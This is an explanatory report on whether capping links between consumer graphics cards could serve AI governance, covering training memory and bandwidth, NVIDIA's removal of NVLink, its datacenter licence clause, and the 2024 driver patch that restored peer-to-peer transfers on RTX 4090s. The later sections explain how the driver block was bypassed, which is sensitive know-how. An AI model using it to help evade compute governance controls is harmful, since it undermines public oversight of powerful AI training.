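# Limiting how consumer graphics cards work together as a tool of AI governance

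## How graphics cards share work, and what a limit on sharing would restrict

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video games, but they also suit the neural networks behind modern AI, which mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers. A graphics card is a GPU on a board with its own memory, though people use the terms interchangeably. NVIDIA, the largest maker, sells GeForce RTX cards to consumers for gaming and much more expensive data-centre cards, such as the H200, for AI.

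Training a large AI model takes more than one card, so developers put several cards in one computer, called a node, and network many nodes into a cluster. How well the cards work together depends on how fast they can exchange data. Limiting the links between cards is therefore a possible tool of AI governance, the effort to bring powerful AI under some public control. A government or a manufacturer could limit these links without slowing the individual cards. Such a limit, whether in hardware, software or law, is called a link cap.

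### Why one card is not enough

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the card runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to find which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error. These directions are called gradients. An update rule called the optimiser uses them to calculate new weights. The most common optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight.

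*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts the memory needed for training as two bytes for each weight, two for its gradient and eight for the optimiser's averages. That makes at least 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the more usual figure of 16 bytes, which allows for a second, more precise copy of each weight. A model of 8 billion parameters then needs 128 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so at 16 bytes per parameter, two billion parameters fill the larger card. The intermediate results of each layer, called activations, need additional memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model reading a single text of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they take up 68 GB unless the software discards most of them and recomputes them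 later.

The MegaTrain software gets round the memory problem by keeping the weights and optimiser state in the computer's main memory, which is cheaper and larger, and streaming them through the card one layer at a time. With 1.5 TB of main memory, Yuan and colleagues could train models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200.

The time needed to train a model on one card is harder to get round. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090s. The job took 22,514 card-hours, which is more than two and a half years on one card. They finished in 17.6 days by using 24 cards at first and 96 later. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take one such card about ninety years.

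### The paths between cards

Data moves much faster within a card than over any path off it. The memory chips sit beside the processor and deliver 1,800 GB a second on an RTX 5090 and 4,800 GB a second on an H200.

NVLink is NVIDIA's own direct connection between GPUs. On the RTX 3090, it used a small bridge that could join only two neighbouring cards. NVIDIA's white paper on the chip describes four links that together carry 56.25 GB/s in each direction. The data-centre version is much faster. NVIDIA rates the H200's NVLink at 900 GB/s, counting both directions, and in servers with eight of these cards, a switching chip lets any card reach any other at full speed. NVIDIA dropped the connector from high-end GeForce cards in 2022, and its *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists NVLink as absent.

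Cards without NVLink communicate over PCIe, the standard slot and bus that connects a card to the rest of its computer. A full-size slot has 16 lanes, and each new generation of the standard doubles the speed. With peer-to-peer access (P2P), one card can read or write another card's memory directly across this bus.

NVIDIA's driver blocks peer-to-peer (P2P) transfers, in which one card copies data directly to another, on GeForce cards. Training software for these cards, such as *LLMQ* (2025), therefore has to be able to send data through the host, meaning the main processor and its memory. In this fallback, called host staging, the first card copies its data into main memory and the second card copies it out. Host staging roughly halves the speed because it makes two copies where P2P makes one. Luo, Cui and colleagues measured 31.5 GB/s one way between RTX 5090s with staging and 56 GB/s with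 P2P.

Between nodes, data passes through a network adapter, which sits in a PCIe slot. Large AI clusters often use InfiniBand networks. An adapter such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. GPUDirect RDMA, the network counterpart to P2P, lets the adapter read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, data must pass through main memory at both ends. NVIDIA withholds this feature from GeForce cards too.

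The number of network adapters matters as much as their speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes data-centre nodes with eight adapters, one for each GPU. The Puro-2B cluster had a single 400-gigabit adapter for the eight cards in each node, which gives each card a little over 6 GB/s when all eight send at once.

Manufacturers often advertise a link's speed as the sum of both directions, which can make comparisons misleading. Roitman puts NVLink on the H100, the H200's predecessor, at 28 times the speed of PCIe, but this compares a two-way figure for NVLink with a one-way figure for PCIe Gen 4. The ratio is 14 when both are measured the same way. The table gives one-way and two-way speeds, and the time each link would need at its full rated speed to send 16 GB one way. That is the size of the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

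| Link | Each way | Both ways | Time for 16 GB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H200 | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.04 s | NVIDIA |
| PCIe Gen 5, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 0.25 s | Roitman |
| NVLink bridge, RTX 3090 | 56.25 GB/s | 112.5 GB/s | 0.28 s | NVIDIA |
| InfiniBand, 400 Gbps | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 0.32 s | Roitman |
| PCIe Gen 4, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 0.50 s | Roitman |

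A consumer card in a Gen 5 slot therefore has a slightly faster connection to another card than the old bridge gave an RTX 3090, if P2P works. An H200's connection is seven times as fast as the Gen 5 connection.

### Three ways to split the training

How much these speeds matter depends on what the cards have to send, and developers have some choice in that.

Data parallelism splits each batch of training examples among the cards, each of which holds a full copy of the model. All the copies must make the same update at the end of a step, so the cards combine their gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up corresponding numbers from every card and gives each card the totals. (NVIDIA's test tool reports the speed of an all-reduce as bus bandwidth, a figure scaled so that runs with different numbers of cards can be compared.) In the common ring method, each of *N* cards sends 2(*N*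 − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter model on eight cards, that comes to 28 GB per card. That is a lot of data, but it moves only once per step, and developers can make the steps longer by putting more examples into each. A step in the Puro-2B run covered 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 6.3 million tokens.

The drawback is that each card must hold a full copy of the model, and a consumer card runs out of room once the model grows past a couple of billion parameters. Software can instead give each card a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. Each card then fetches the missing weights from the others, layer by layer, as the calculation reaches them. This saves memory but greatly increases traffic between the cards. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which communication took about 70 per cent of training time on consumer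 servers.

A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Pipeline parallelism gives each card a group of consecutive layers. For each small batch, a card sends the next card only the activations from its last layer, and receives only the matching gradients back. Each transfer is 2*sbh* bytes, where *s* is the length of the sequences, *b* their number and *h* the width of the model. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model 4,096 numbers wide, each transfer is about 34 MB.

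The drawback of pipelines is that cards sit idle for part of each step. The last card is idle until the first batch reaches it, and again at the end of the step while the final gradients travel back to the first card. In the simplest schedule, with *S* groups of layers and *M* small batches per step, the idle share is (*S* − 1)/(*M* + *S* − 1). With eight groups and 32 batches, the cards are idle 18 per cent of the time.

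Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the cards. Each card multiplies by its own part of the layer's weights, and the cards then sum their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce. The usual scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers therefore needs 128 all-reduces of 34 MB each, or about 4.3 GB, for one 4,096-token sequence. A training step of a hundred sequences would require about 430 GB, whereas data parallelism sums 16 GB of gradients per step regardless of the number of sequences. Much of the tensor-parallel traffic is also hard to overlap with other computation, because the next calculation needs its result.

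Roitman therefore advises developers to keep tensor parallelism inside a node with NVLink and to use only pipeline and data parallelism between nodes. Luo, Cui and colleagues combined data and pipeline parallelism on their RTX 5090s, without tensor parallelism. So a cap on link speed would most restrict tensor parallelism, which builders of consumer clusters can already do without, at least for a model of that size.

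### The governance question

The industry shipped 11.2 million graphics boards for PCs in the third quarter of 2026, and 44.8 million in 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). About 90 per cent of the desktop cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 were NVIDIA's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Many of these boards are modest, but five RTX 5090s, which are among the best, match the peak arithmetic speed of one H200 in a common 16-bit number format. RTX 5090s are also cheap. Luo, Cui and colleagues put one at 31 cents an hour and an H200 at four dollars, although the first figure is their own hardware and electricity cost spread over five years and the second is a public rental price.

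Consumer cards ship without per-card governance features, which are functions built into a chip that report or restrict its use, such as location checks, expiring licences, or attestation of the work it has done. Adding them to tens of millions of gaming cards would burden many people who only play games. A link cap might make that unnecessary, because if consumer cards could not be combined into a large training system, a regulator could apply the features only to chips built for clusters. Whether a cap can do this depends partly on which activity it is meant to stop.

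Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, is the largest of these activities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. On 24 cards, Luo, Cui and colleagues sustained 238 trillion operations a second per card. They report a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU, the share of peak arithmetic speed that training achieves) of about 73 per cent. At that rate, a run at the Californian threshold would take about 13,000 card-years, so 53,000 cards could in principle finish it in three months. That is about one card for every 850 graphics boards shipped in 2025, so the supply of cards is a weak barrier. Maintaining the rate would be harder, because 53,000 cards would have to sum their gradients across thousands of nodes. Speed per card in the Puro-2B run had already fallen to 192 trillion operations a second on 96 cards, where this summing took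 a larger part of each step. A link cap is therefore probably best suited to restricting systems on the scale of 53,000 cards.

Small-scale training needs little equipment. The Puro-2B run cost less than $6,900 in computing, and the resulting model came close to matching Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, needs even less. Luo, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 235 billion parameters on one server with eight RTX 4090s. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. To stop work like this, a cap would have to limit how cards share work inside a single computer, which would restrict university laboratories and small companies as well as anyone the regulator was worried about.

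Running a trained model doesn't require storing gradients or optimiser state. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 GB and fits on one gaming card. A 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 GB and needs five RTX 5090s, or fewer if the user compresses the weights. A cap could slow the larger model, because its cards must pass activations to one another. It would not slow the smaller one, even across a warehouse full of cards, because each card can run its own copy without any link to the others.

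## The removal of SLI and NVLink from GeForce cards

From 2004 to 2022, NVIDIA sold GeForce cards that owners could join with a small bridge across the tops of the boards. The early bridges were for games and carried little data. Later ones used NVLink, which was fast enough to help with AI training, but NVIDIA included it on only a few models before dropping it. NVIDIA has attributed the removal to engineering and cost. Many of its customers believe it wanted to stop cheap cards from competing with its data-centre products.

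### What SLI did, and why games stopped using it

NVIDIA introduced its Scalable Link Interface (SLI) in 2004 to speed up games with a second graphics card, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti NVLink SLI Scaling Explored*. Some later cards worked in groups of three or four. In a pair, the cards usually took turns, with one drawing the odd-numbered frames and the other the even-numbered. The second card then sent its finished frames over the bridge connecting them to the card attached to the monitor.

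Finished frames are small by the standards of AI training. At four bytes per pixel, a 4K frame takes up 33 MB, so a card that draws 60 of them a second sends about 2 GB/s. Guru3D's *NVLINK SLI / Overclocking Scanner and connectors* gives the same figure for the bandwidth of the last and fastest SLI bridges, and 1 GB/s for ordinary ones. SLI also didn't increase usable memory, because each card needed its own copy of the scene, so two 8 GB cards could only draw scenes that fit into 8 GB.

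NVIDIA first restricted SLI for groups of more than two cards. PCWorld reported that for the GTX 10 series, NVIDIA limited three- and four-card SLI to a handful of benchmark programs and supported only pairs in games.

Support for pairs of cards lasted a few years longer. In most games, NVIDIA's driver had divided the work between the cards, following a profile that NVIDIA wrote for each game. The newer programming interfaces DirectX 12 and Vulkan let a game's developers divide the work themselves, and TechPowerUp found in the notes to a new driver that the RTX 30 series supported only this method. NVIDIA stopped adding profiles for older cards on 1 January 2021. The FPS Review, in *NVIDIA Will No Longer Provide SLI Driver Profiles*, guessed that most developers wouldn't bother, since few players had two cards. Dividing the work is also harder in many newer games because they reuse parts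 of the previous frame, which is in the other card's memory when two cards take turns drawing frames.

### NVLink on GeForce cards

NVLink came from supercomputing. NVIDIA designed it to connect GPUs to each other and to the main processor, and IBM built it into its Power 8 processors, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink*. Intel and AMD processors don't support it, so in an ordinary PC it can only connect GPUs to each other.

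NVLink reached GeForce cards with the RTX 20 series in 2018. The RTX 2080 Ti had two links, which together carried 100 GB/s counting both directions, and the RTX 2080 had one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored*. The RTX 2070 had no connector. The bridge cost $79 and joined at most two cards. In the next series, NVIDIA kept NVLink only on the most expensive model, the $1,499 RTX 3090, and later on the RTX 3090 Ti. These were the last GeForce cards to have it.

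| Card | Link between cards | Link speed, both ways | PCIe speed, both ways | Source for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 | SLI bridge | about 2 GB/s | 32 GB/s | Guru3D |
| RTX 2080 | NVLink | 50 GB/s | 32 GB/s | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 2080 Ti | NVLink | 100 GB/s | 32 GB/s | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 3090, 3090 Ti | NVLink | 112.5 GB/s | 64 GB/s | NVIDIA |
| RTX 4090 | none | – | 64 GB/s | Windows Central |
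| RTX 5090 | none | – | 128 GB/s | Luo and colleagues |

For computing, NVLink's advantage over SLI went beyond speed. An SLI bridge passed finished frames between cards, whereas NVLink lets each card read and write the other's memory. Two linked RTX 3090s can therefore exchange gradients and activations directly, and suitable software can spread a model across their combined 48 GB. NVIDIA advertised this ability for two more expensive cards that used the same chip, the RTX A6000 for workstations and the A40 for data centres. A linked pair of either card offered 96 GB.

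### Huang's explanation

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained the removal to reporters after the launch of the RTX 4090 in 2022. He said NVIDIA had wanted to use the area taken up by input-output circuits, which carry signals on and off the chip, for AI processing. He also said the new generation of chips, Ada Lovelace, was based on PCIe Gen 5, so cards could exchange data peer to peer through their slots. He called this "sufficiently fast" and "a better trade off", as quoted in Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090*.

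Huang was wrong that Ada cards supported PCIe Gen 5. When TechPowerUp asked NVIDIA to confirm his remark, the company replied that only the power connector was Gen 5, as btarunr reported in *Jensen Confirms*. NVIDIA added that Gen 4 offered plenty of bandwidth for graphics. That may be true, but it doesn't help people who use the cards for computing. A Gen 4 slot is slower than the RTX 3090's bridge, and host staging, which the driver forces on GeForce cards, halves the slot's speed. Two RTX 3090s with a bridge therefore exchange data roughly three and a half times as fast as two RTX 4090s. The later RTX 5090 does have a Gen 5 interface, but the driver forces host staging on that card too.

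His point about chip area is more plausible. According to NVIDIA's white paper on Ada, the RTX 4090's chip is slightly smaller than the RTX 3090 Ti's, at 608.5 square millimetres against 628.4, but has 2.7 times as many transistors. The card has twelve times as much L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory, and is about twice as fast at 16-bit AI arithmetic. Most of this gain must have come from a finer manufacturing process, and it's hard to say how much the space saved on NVLink contributed. NVIDIA could also have made the chip larger, since the RTX 2080 Ti's measured 754 square millimetres, so leaving out NVLink was a choice about cost and priorities.

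An NVIDIA staff member made the cost argument more directly in *RTX A6000 ADA*, a thread on the company's developer forum, writing that 99 per cent of end users would never use NVLink on a GeForce card and that including it would make the cards more expensive.

A Gigabyte circuit board briefly raised the possibility that NVIDIA had decided late to drop NVLink. Roman Hartung, an overclocker known as der8auer, took apart a Gigabyte RTX 4090 and found a space for the NVLink contacts, but no copper. Tom's Hardware suggested that Gigabyte may have reused its RTX 3090 Ti board, since the old and new chips have matching pins, or that NVIDIA may have told Gigabyte about the change too late for a redesign. Pictures of boards from Asus, Colorful, MSI, Palit and Zotac showed no such space. The Gigabyte board is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond an old board layout, and it doesn't show that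 the chip contains a working link that someone could switch back on.

### Did NVIDIA want to protect its data-centre sales?

The simpler of two commercial explanations is that NVIDIA removed NVLink from GeForce cards so that professionals would have to buy workstation cards, as one reader argued in the comments under btarunr's report. But the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same chip as the RTX 4090, has no NVLink either, as Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada 48GB PCIe Active GPU* confirms. The L40, a data-centre card with that chip, also lacks it, according to an NVIDIA data sheet (2023). Both replaced cards that could be linked in pairs.

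NVIDIA could have kept NVLink from gamers more easily by leaving it in the chip and disabling it on the cheaper boards. It did this in the previous generation, when the RTX 3080 and RTX 3090 used the same chip design but only the RTX 3090 had the link. It still limits AI arithmetic on GeForce cards in a similar way. In a common 16-bit training format, NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion operations a second and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, at 364 trillion, although the RTX 6000 Ada has only 11 per cent more of the units that do this work. Removing NVLink from the whole chip therefore fits Huang's account better than it fits a plan to withhold the link from gamers.

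The more serious version is that NVIDIA was protecting the H100, its leading data-centre card at the time, from both GeForce and workstation cards. A participant in the forum thread argued that two linked RTX 6000 Adas would rival an H100 at half the price. This is an overstatement, because two of the cards have about 74 per cent of the peak 16-bit speed of an H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic, and only 40 per cent of the H200's memory bandwidth. Still, a pair, with 96 GB of memory in total, would have been enough for many laboratories.

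One scientist in the thread was in this position. His group trained neural networks on two linked RTX A6000s, in a machine he priced at about $15,000. The NVIDIA staff member suggested using PCIe instead or renting from a cloud provider. The scientist expected PCIe to slow training and ruled out the cloud, partly for fear of data leaks. He planned to keep his old cards, and named a pair of H100s as the next possible upgrade because they would still have NVLink. So the removal pushed at least one customer towards a data-centre product, but this doesn't prove that NVIDIA removed the link for that purpose.

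The evidence for the commercial explanation is circumstantial, and the two explanations could both be true. Few gamers used NVLink, it took up chip area, and NVIDIA had little incentive to keep it for the laboratories that did use it. Huang's error about PCIe Gen 5 weakens his account, because the card he was launching didn't have the replacement he described. But he may have misspoken, since the power connector's name makes that mistake easy.

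### The licence clause on data centres

NVIDIA's software licence is better evidence of commercial motives. A GeForce card needs NVIDIA's driver to work at full capacity, and buyers own the card but only license the driver. Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA added a clause with the wording "The SOFTWARE is not licensed for datacenter deployment" and an exception for blockchain processing. The licence still contained this wording in 2026.

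Accounts of the date differ. According to TechPowerUp, the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet told customers on 21 December 2017 that NVIDIA had revised the terms on 30 November. It also reportedly suspended new orders for some of its GPU servers. The Register, in *Nvidia* (2018), found a stored copy of the licence dated 31 December that did not yet include the clause.

A spokesperson told The Register that NVIDIA had never designed GeForce cards for the heat and round-the-clock operation of data centres. The blockchain exception makes it hard to accept this as the whole reason for the clause. Morris (2018) noted in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* that the exception mostly covers the mining of cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum. Mining also runs large numbers of cards day and night. Unlike miners, AI developers were likely to buy NVIDIA's Tesla data-centre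 cards, which were far more expensive. A Tesla V100 cost more than $9,000, compared with $699 for a GTX 1080 Ti. The V100 was much faster, but a technician at a medical research facility told The Register that cheap cards were good enough for much of its work. DatacenterDynamics reported in *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers pay for Tesla cards.

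The clause is a loose limit on clusters. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda, a company that sells GPU computers, points out that the licence doesn't define "datacenter". When asked for a definition, NVIDIA's spokesperson described larger deployments, often in racks of many servers, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. The spokesperson also said NVIDIA did not intend to prohibit research below that scale and would discuss unlicensed uses with customers case by case.

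The clause probably most affects companies that rent out computing. They operate in public, many of them need NVIDIA's goodwill to obtain other products, and the licence separately forbids customers to "provide commercial hosting services" with the driver. Luo and colleagues state that the RTX 5090 has no widely available public rental channel because of the licence, so their hourly price is an estimate. They don't describe a survey of rental companies, and they mention private providers who confirmed similar prices, so some rental evidently happens. The researchers also trained on up to 96 of the cards despite the clause, with Yanfu Investments providing some of the computing resources. The licence seems to make consumer cards harder to rent by the hour but do much less to stop a group that buys them or finds a sponsor.

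### No sign of a governance motive

Neither Huang nor NVIDIA's staff gave AI governance or export control as a reason for removing NVLink or for restricting data-centre use. NVIDIA's critics didn't suspect such a motive either, and argued only about money. The GeForce licence requires users to obey US export law, but this is a general condition in its final paragraph and isn't about linking cards.

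The timing and size of the US limit on link speed also make an export-control motive unlikely. The United States first limited the link speed of exported AI chips in October 2022, after NVIDIA had designed and announced the RTX 4090. The limit was 600 GB/s, more than five times the speed of the RTX 3090's bridge.

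## How direct memory access between cards was disabled and restored

When NVIDIA dropped NVLink from the RTX 4090 in 2022, Jensen Huang told reporters that cards could exchange data peer to peer (P2P) through their PCIe slots instead. NVIDIA's first drivers for the card offered P2P, but the data arrived corrupted. In March 2023, NVIDIA released a driver that reported P2P as unavailable. A little over a year later, outside programmers got it working by changing source code that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA's block is a real case of a link cap enforced by software, so it matters how people bypassed it and what they gained.

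### How one card reaches another's memory

Devices on a PCIe bus use addresses to reach each other. When the computer starts, it gives each device one or more ranges of addresses, called BARs after the base address registers that hold their starting points. If the main processor or another device writes to an address in a card's range, the bus carries the data to that card. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* explains that a device reads and writes another device's range in the same way as main memory. On NVIDIA's cards, the range called BAR1 gives access to the card's own memory.

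Suppose card A holds gradients that card B needs. Card A exposes its memory through the BAR1 window. The driver adds the window's addresses to card B's page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations. Card B can then copy the gradients directly from A's memory into its own, without passing them through main memory. The main processor only has to start the transfer.

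With host staging, neither card can access the other's memory directly, so the data passes through a buffer that the driver reserves in main memory. Training software usually checks whether the driver reports P2P as available and falls back to staging if it doesn't, so NVIDIA can turn P2P off for most users just by changing what the driver reports.

For a long time, most cards had windows too small for this kind of copying. On NVIDIA's Kepler cards, from 2012, the smallest window was 256 MB, and NVIDIA reserved 32 MB of that for internal use. The remaining 224 MB would cover less than one per cent of an RTX 4090's memory. Some data-centre cards had windows of 16 GB or more, but NVIDIA warns that windows this large can stop older motherboards from starting.

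Speed also depends on the route between the cards. Data moves fastest when it passes only through PCIe switches, which are chips that connect several devices. Going through the main processor is slower, and on some processors reading from another card is much slower still. In a server with two processors, data may also have to cross the link between them, which according to NVIDIA's guide can severely limit the speed or may not work reliably. The guide is about network adapters and other devices that exchange data with a GPU, but the same constraints apply to two GPUs on the same bus.

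### Corrupted data on the RTX 4090

Puget Systems, a workstation builder, investigated the RTX 4090 in early 2023 after a reader raised concerns about using the cards in pairs. It ran NVIDIA's sample programs and several real workloads on an AMD machine and an Intel machine. One of the samples, simpleP2P, checks whether the driver reports P2P as available, copies a block of numbers from one card to the other, and verifies the result. On two RTX 4090s, the driver reported that P2P was available and the copy ran at 25 GB/s, but the result contained zeros where there should have been 4, 8 and 12.

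Another of NVIDIA's sample programs measures speed without checking the data. It gave 54 GB/s with P2P on, counting both directions, and 31 GB/s with P2P off. Anyone who ran only this test would have concluded that P2P worked well.

Real training jobs failed. MinGPT, a small language model that Puget uses as a benchmark, stopped with an error on both machines because its probabilities were no longer valid numbers. PyTorch's standard program for data-parallel training hung on the AMD machine and finished on the Intel machine, but Puget had no confirmation that the Intel result was correct. Two RTX 3090s, for which the driver reported no P2P, completed all the jobs that didn't need P2P. Two RTX 6000 Adas passed every test with P2P on, although a faulty motherboard slowed them in the AMD machine.

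Customers had found the same fault. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reported that copied data arrived as all zeros or as NaN ("not a number"). Turning off P2P in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between cards, stopped AMD machines from hanging but did not stop the corruption. In *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user who had replaced two RTX 3090s with two RTX 4090s still had problems after trying every workaround they could find. The RTX 3090s had needed no workarounds, even without an NVLink bridge.

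NVIDIA eventually replied in the *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail* thread. According to its engineers, the RTX 4090 did not support P2P, the driver should not have reported it as available, and future drivers would report "No". A similar answer in another PyTorch thread, *RTX 4090 2way cannot train model; it stuck*, described P2P on the card as "an unsupported configuration" and added that the coming driver would prevent the hangs and corruption without enabling P2P. The person who had asked wrote that they would not have bought the machine if they had known.

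The corrected driver, version 525.105.17, came out on 30 March 2023. When Puget Systems repeated its tests in April, simpleP2P detected no P2P, and the speed test measured 31 GB/s whether or not it requested P2P. The minGPT job finished this time, but a numerical computing benchmark that had worked with the earlier driver now crashed. Puget reported that NVIDIA intended P2P to be unavailable on GeForce cards.

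The correction does not seem to have reached all drivers at once. In NVIDIA's forum thread, a user of the later driver version 545.29.06 still saw the original failure. Another user eventually wrote that the latest drivers reported P2P as off, but by then that user had switched to a modified driver in which P2P worked.

NVIDIA more likely never planned to support P2P on the RTX 4090, and the first drivers reported it by mistake. The RTX 3090 already lacked P2P over PCIe, so the corrected driver brought the RTX 4090 into line with the card it replaced. If this explanation is right, Huang was wrong at the launch about P2P as well as about PCIe Gen 5. His remark suggests another possibility, that NVIDIA may have meant the card to have P2P and withdrew it after finding the fault. Either way, customers who believed him had lost NVLink and did not get the replacement.

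### Which cards have P2P

NVIDIA allows P2P on some workstation cards as well as on data-centre cards, so Luo and colleagues are too broad when they write that it disables P2P over PCIe on every card not made for data centres. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a thread from March 2025, NVIDIA's support staff wrote that the GeForce RTX 50 series does not support P2P but that data-centre cards and Quadro RTX cards, the workstation line, do. Puget's tests of the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, are consistent with NVIDIA's statement.

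NVIDIA allows P2P on the RTX 3090 over NVLink but blocks it over PCIe, so test results for the card can seem to conflict. Puget found no P2P, but did not mention using a bridge. A status report in *RTX 3090 + NVLink + CUDA P2P*, from a machine with a bridge, lists P2P as supported over NVLink. A user with seven RTX 3090s, sheepymeh (2024), measured both setups with NVIDIA's standard driver. Two cards joined by a bridge exchanged data at about 100 GB/s, counting both directions, while pairs without one reached between 9 and 16 GB/s.

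| Card | P2P over PCIe with NVIDIA's driver | P2P over NVLink | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | no | yes, with a bridge | Puget Systems, sheepymeh |
| RTX 4090 | reported but faulty at first; off since driver 525.105.17 | no NVLink | Puget Systems |
| RTX 5090 | no | no NVLink | NVIDIA support staff |
| RTX 6000 Ada (workstation) | yes | no NVLink | Puget Systems |

Even on a supported card, P2P can fail if the rest of the machine is unsuitable. *P2P access Ada GPUs with PCIe switch* describes two professional RTX 5000 Ada GPUs connected through a switch on a custom board. The driver reported P2P as available, but the copied data failed the check, much as it had on the early RTX 4090s.

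### The 2024 patch

NVIDIA's Linux driver consists mainly of kernel modules, which run inside the operating system and control the hardware, and user-space libraries, which programs call to use the card. NVIDIA first released the source code of a set of kernel modules in May 2022, under the MIT and GPL licences, which let anyone change and share the code. The release was mainly for data-centre cards, and support for GeForce was still at an early stage. NVIDIA has since published the modules' source code with every driver release.

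The code that sets up BAR1 windows and page tables is in the kernel modules, so from 2022 anyone could read and change it. NVIDIA also uses the same code for many different cards. Programmers interested in the RTX 4090 could therefore see how the driver handled P2P on the H100 and try the same method on the cheaper card.

In April 2024, tinygrad, an open-source project that makes neural network software, published a modified copy (a fork) of the modules. Users had filed bug reports by mid-April. The project's README explains how the patch works, and other users quote it at length in the discussion of Ivan04012025's (2025) bug report, *RTX4090 and RTX4060Ti no P2P*.

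According to the README, NVIDIA's cards normally handle P2P through a hardware interface called a mailbox, which NVIDIA designed when windows were small. On the RTX 4090, this interface is either missing or disabled. The early drivers tried to use it anyway and sent data out on the bus, but it did not reach its destination. That would explain why Puget measured high speeds but found zeros where the data should have been.

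Unlike older consumer cards, the RTX 4090 had a 32 GB BAR1 window, larger than its 24 GB of memory. NVIDIA had given the H100 a newer form of P2P that uses BAR1 directly and needs no mailbox. The driver normally selects the right routines for each type of chip, but the tinygrad programmers bypassed this selection and ran the H100's routines on an RTX 4090. The driver's log then showed a mapping of about 25.4 billion bytes, nearly all of the card's memory.

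Copying between cards still failed. NVIDIA's code had marked the other card's memory in the page tables as "peer" memory, a type that the RTX 4090 did not seem to support. The programmers changed the label to the one for main memory, which also lies across the PCIe bus, and removed an identification number that was corrupting the page tables. A test copy then ran at 24 GB/s, but the data still failed the check. In the finished method, as *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026) describes it, each card writes directly to the other's physical addresses as if they were part of the computer's main memory.

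The patch only connects two abilities that the RTX 4090's hardware already had. The card could send data to any address on the bus, and its window covered all of its memory. NVIDIA had not connected the two in the driver.

This makes the restriction mostly a matter of software, although the missing mailbox remains unexplained. The RTX 6000 Ada uses the same chip as the RTX 4090 and has working P2P. Either the chip contains a mailbox that NVIDIA switches off on GeForce cards, or the workstation card uses another method, and the README does not settle which. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* calls the block purely a way to push customers towards professional cards. The difference between the two cards supports that view, but NVIDIA gave no reason for the policy in its forum replies.

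Publishing the source made the patch much easier to write, but keeping it secret might not have protected the block for long. Luo and colleagues found that GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA offers on its professional cards, was also blocked in software on RTX 5090s. They could remove that block even though it was in a part of the driver whose source NVIDIA does not publish.

### Limits of the patch, and later versions

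The patch cannot add an NVLink connector or make a PCIe slot faster. On RTX 4090s, the tinygrad example reached a little over 50 GB/s in both directions combined, out of a theoretical 64 GB/s, and one user who tried to reproduce it got about 40 GB/s. Two RTX 3090s with an NVLink bridge still transfer data about twice as fast as the tinygrad example.

The first version could leave owners of bridged RTX 3090s worse off. sheepymeh found that it raised PCIe transfer speed from 15.8 to 50.2 GB/s but cut the speed over the NVLink bridge from about 100 to 17 GB/s. Another user reported memory errors on RTX 3090s. According to the README, only some RTX 3090s have the large window that the method needs.

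P2P can also fail between different card models. Ivan04012025 could not get it to work between an RTX 4090 and an RTX 4060 Ti, although NVIDIA's settings program showed that both supported Resizable BAR, which lets the main processor access all of a card's memory at once. Another participant knew of a machine with four RTX 4090s and a professional A6000 in which P2P worked only after the owner disabled the A6000. Nobody in the discussion established the cause. People building clusters would probably buy identical cards, so this limit mostly affects hobbyists who add cards one at a time.

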